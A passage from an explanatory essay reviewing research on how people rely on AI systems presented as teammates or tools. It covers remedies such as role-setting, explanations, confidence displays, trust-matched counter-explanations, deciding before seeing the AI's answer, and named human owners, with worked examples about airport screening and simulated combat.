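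Evidence from outside aviation doesn't fill the gap. Players in Walliser's naval game trusted a "teammate" more than a "tool", but the tool group was also allowed to bypass its partner. "Wingman" already has a precise meaning in the service where US fighter pilots work, and they know from their own flying how much a human wingman does. That knowledge might keep them from reading too much into the word, or it might equally lead them to expect more help than the naval players would, including help the drone can't give.

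Future pilots may have less of this experience. The essay from the U.S. Naval Institute suggests using autonomous aircraft in primary flight training, where students learn to fly in formation by following a steady lead. An autonomous aircraft flying a fixed circuit could be that lead, so students would first learn what a wingman does by flying as wingman to a machine.

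## What keeps reliance accurate when a machine is presented as a teammate?

People rely on a machine more accurately when they have information that helps them tell its good answers from its bad ones, or when something makes them reconsider when they trust it too much or too little. Replacing "teammate" with a milder word probably helps much less. But nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on AI advice that didn't call the machine a teammate.

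| Remedy | What it changes | Tested with a machine "teammate"? | Effect on accepting wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "support" or "assistant" | The label | "Support" only, in written descriptions | Not measured |
| Setting goals and clarifying roles | The working procedure | Yes | Not measured |
| Explaining what the machine considers | The user's knowledge | No | Less, but only compared with an earlier study |
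| Showing a confidence value each time | The user's knowledge | No | No detectable change |
| Matching explanations to current trust | The user's knowledge | No | Less when trust was high |
| Deciding before seeing the machine's answer | The working procedure | Not against seeing it first | Slightly less in some experiments |
| Naming a human owner | Who answers for the result | No | Not measured |

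### A milder word

Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that "support" may suit today's AI systems better than "teammate", because it could keep some benefits of a collaborative role without the drawbacks. Their experiments hardly test this, because they did not compare "support" with "tool" or give the students a chance to catch the AI's errors.

"Assistant" may not be neutral either. *The New Excuse*, an article from the consulting firm Korn Ferry, blames words such as "assistant" and "agent" for encouraging people to see AI as human. This is only an opinion, but there is evidence that plain language doesn't prevent overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason called their system "the AI", and doctors who trusted it highly still accepted about a quarter of its misdiagnoses. In the experiment with managers, those at firms that list AI agents on their organisational charts missed most of the errors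 even when they thought a tool had written the drafts, so dropping the word "employee" would still have left most errors undetected.

Business writers disagree more about the label "employee" than about what companies should do with AI agents. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises companies to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. Kropp and colleagues advise the opposite in the title of their article, and want firms to redesign their workflows so that human judgement accompanies AI output. But Kropp, who also wants clearly defined roles, told Fortune (2026) that companies may name their agents and put them on the organisation chart, as long as they expect people's behaviour to change.

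Other kinds of introduction can make people rely on an AI less. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw an overview of an AI's values before writing with its help. Relying on an AI less isn't necessarily better, though, and it is hard to judge whether it is in a writing task, where most suggestions are neither right nor wrong.

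### Setting goals and dividing the work

Walliser and colleagues (2019) tested a remedy on a machine teammate. Their second experiment, which Shaw describes, used the same naval game as the first but had no "tool" group. Half of the 60 participants believed their partner was an autonomous system. Before the game, some participants completed an online exercise in which they set goals and clarified each partner's role. The others played Quadra, a cooperative version of Tetris. Quadra also gave them some experience of cooperating, so cooperation alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

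The exercise raised nine of the ten attitude ratings, including trust, and left only collaborative climate unchanged. It also raised all three performance scores, which the teammate instruction in the first experiment had not done. Shaw doesn't report the size of the gains, but with about 30 people in each group, the overall score must have improved by at least about 0.7 standard deviations to reach the reported significance level. As with other small experiments, this probably overestimates the true effect. The exercise helped people with human and autonomous partners about equally. It is unclear which partners did better overall, because Shaw describes the autonomous ones as better in the text, but a note under the results table implies the reverse.

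Players may have scored higher because they and their partner stopped firing at the same missiles, so the higher score doesn't show that they got better at noticing the partner's mistakes. Clear roles could even make mistakes harder to notice, because a player who knows that the partner covers the left side has less reason to look there. The exercise also raised trust without changing what the partner could do, and the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. To improve calibration, a discussion of roles would have to cover what the machine can't do. At the airport, the screener might learn that the program never reports an unreadable image, so she has to look for those herself.

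We also don't know whether the exercise works only when the machine is presented as a teammate. People might benefit just as much from setting goals and deciding who does what with a machine that everyone calls a tool.

Roles can also change over time. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that people are more receptive when an AI starts in a supporting role and takes on responsibility gradually. This finding concerns acceptance, but an airport could use the same approach to make reliance more accurate, by letting the program clear bags alone only after people have checked enough of its decisions. Twenty correct decisions in a row would be weak evidence, but if careful checks of 300 randomly chosen bags find no errors, the airport can be about 95% confident that the program errs on fewer than 1% of similar bags (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

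### Explaining how the machine works

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested two kinds of information about a decision aid called Caskade. Students steered a simulated ship away from collisions, and Caskade recommended which way to turn. The students had learned a navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. Sometimes a left turn was better, but they were reluctant to follow Caskade when it recommended one.

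In the first experiment, 72 students read beforehand that Caskade took the rules into account, along with safety and efficiency. Its turning advice was right in 28 of 32 cases. The students followed 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier study of a version that ignored the rules. They followed fewer of its wrong recommendations (68% compared with 85%). A label that only made people more willing to accept advice would have raised both percentages.

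The evidence for this apparent improvement in judgement is weak, because the two groups of students came from different studies and Caskade itself had changed along with the instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, Pharmer and colleagues give the earlier study's figure for left turns as 63%, which would mean no improvement. They also contradict themselves on whether the students steered more safely than before. Even with the explanation, students accepted 72% of correct turning advice and 68% of wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two (d′ of about 0.1).

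In the second experiment, all 56 students learned which factors Caskade used, and a randomly assigned half also saw Caskade's confidence value for each recommendation. Seeing the value made no detectable difference to students' trust, safety or how often they followed the advice. Students who saw it accepted 61% of the wrong recommendations and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

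The confidence values may have failed because they varied less than Caskade's accuracy. Caskade was right every time on easy problems, 73% of the time on moderate ones and 59% of the time on hard ones, but its stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%. Students in both groups also followed it less on hard problems, so they may have learned little from the values that they hadn't already noticed. Carter and colleagues had more success with SAM's rising voice, which marked individual errors. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that language models express doubt in words such as "I'm not sure", but note that current models can't do this reliably.

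More explanation can make people accept more of an AI's advice without making them much better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people accepted 68% of an AI's correct advice with the plainest display and 77% with the richest, but their acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56% to 65%. These figures give a d′, which measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong, of about 0.3 for the plainest display and 0.4 for the richest. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring, where written explanations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance.

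*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance only if they made checking the AI's answer easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. If the airport program draws a box around a suspected knife, the screener can check that spot in a second. A paragraph on why a bag seems safe gives her more to read and may persuade her not to look. However, the program can't draw a box around a knife it has missed.

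### Matching explanations to a person's trust

A system could intervene only when a person's trust is unusually high or low, instead of explaining every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this with their doctors and with members of the public answering science questions. If a person's trust rating after a case was below 5 out of 10, the AI gave reasons for its next answer. If the rating was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its next answer might be wrong.

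Supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Giving the same explanations every time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation for every answer also saw many misleading ones, and so trusted the explanations less.

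The approach also worked with a real language model, though a small one from 2024, and with only 30 people in each group.

| Science questions with a language model | No intervention | Matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Making people wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced overreliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, the researchers instead displayed a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work, and this did not help.

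An employer would find the method hard to copy, because few workers learn the right answer after every decision and few would be willing to rate their software all day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what happened in earlier cases, but their best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings. None of their methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust.

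Fixed thresholds are also a crude way to decide when somebody needs a warning. In the simulated versions of these experiments, the AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, so a rating of 9 or 10 was too high. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same rating would be sensible, and a counter-explanation might lead people to reject good advice.

A team label could also cause the system to keep warning people who don't need it, if they rate a "teammate" higher out of politeness but rely on it no more than before. Researchers could test this by running the experiment with both labels and checking whether people who give a rating of 9 behave the same way under each.

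### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Designers can also make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think when they might otherwise just accept the machine's answer. A screener who has already marked a suspicious shape in a bag has a reason to question the program if it clears that bag.

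Whether this pays depends on how often the AI is wrong. Among the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues, those who diagnosed first did 4 percentage points better when the AI was wrong and 2 points worse when it was right. If w is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, then per 100 cases:

gain from deciding first = 4w

loss from deciding first = 2(1 − w)

The gain is larger than the loss only if the AI is wrong more than one third of the time. If it is wrong one time in ten, deciding first is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With only 19 radiologists, the 4 and the 2 are rough estimates, but the calculation shows why the same rule might suit a poor aid and not a good one.

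Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't eliminate overreliance either. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the doctors who overtrusted the AI had all made their own diagnosis first.

The closest test with machine "teammates" is the quiz tournament studied by Gor and colleagues, where teams that answered before seeing the AIs' suggestions tended to rely on the AIs too little. But these teams never saw the suggestions first on comparable questions, so we can't say how much of the under-reliance came from answering first.

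Writing down your own answer before seeing the machine's works better for short judgements than for long documents. A manager who had to write her own budget before opening the AI's draft would lose most of the benefit of having the AI. She could still take a minute to write down the few totals she expects, then compare them with the draft.

### A named human owner

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies give every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work. They also want minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and rules that stop people from requesting a second review instead of checking carefully themselves. Their experiment varied only who had supposedly drafted the documents, so it tested none of these measures. No other experiment seems to have randomly assigned owners to AI agents, though one may exist.

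The case for naming an owner rests on older accountability research, which Wiles and colleagues cite. It found that people examine information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. An AI can't lose its bonus or its job, so holding it responsible has no consequences for anyone. Naming a person would make someone accountable, at least formally.

But the managers in the experiment were already close to being owners, because ALEX-3 reported to them and they had to sign off its work. Those at firms with AI agents on their org charts still missed more of its errors. Naming an owner on the chart may therefore change little unless she also expects someone to check how well she reviewed the work.

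The company's choice of who owns the AI also matters. Krass reports the researchers' view that responsibility belongs with the people who deploy the AI, but they may not be the people who check its output. Wiles and colleagues give the invented example of Heath Ledger, an AI employee that processes invoices and prepares payments for a manager to approve. If the company names the head of technology as Heath Ledger's owner, the manager has one more person to leave the checking to. Making the manager the owner would leave her with no one else to rely on to catch a mistake.

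An experiment in Shaw's report suggests that people may take over a machine teammate's work more often when they have more to lose. Thirty people each defended an area with four drones, while an autonomous team member used another four to defend the area next to it. Everyone received $50, but anyone who scored too low would lose $10 in one group and $40 in the other. The $40 group took over the machine's work more often. Fewer enemies got through, but the group did not score significantly higher.

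The scoring rules show why taking over more often didn't necessarily pay. When a high-value enemy entered the machine's area, the player earned 50 points if the machine destroyed it and lost 30 if it got through. Taking over and destroying it earned 30. If p is the chance that the machine will miss, and the player never misses, taking over pays when:

30 > 50(1 − p) − 30p

This is true only if p is more than one quarter. The rule for low-value enemies gives the same result. Players with more money at stake had a stronger reason to get this decision right, but the higher stakes didn't help them predict when the machine was likely to miss. Similarly, a named owner would have a reason to decide carefully but wouldn't know when to rely on the company's AI unless the company also gave her a record of where it makes mistakes.
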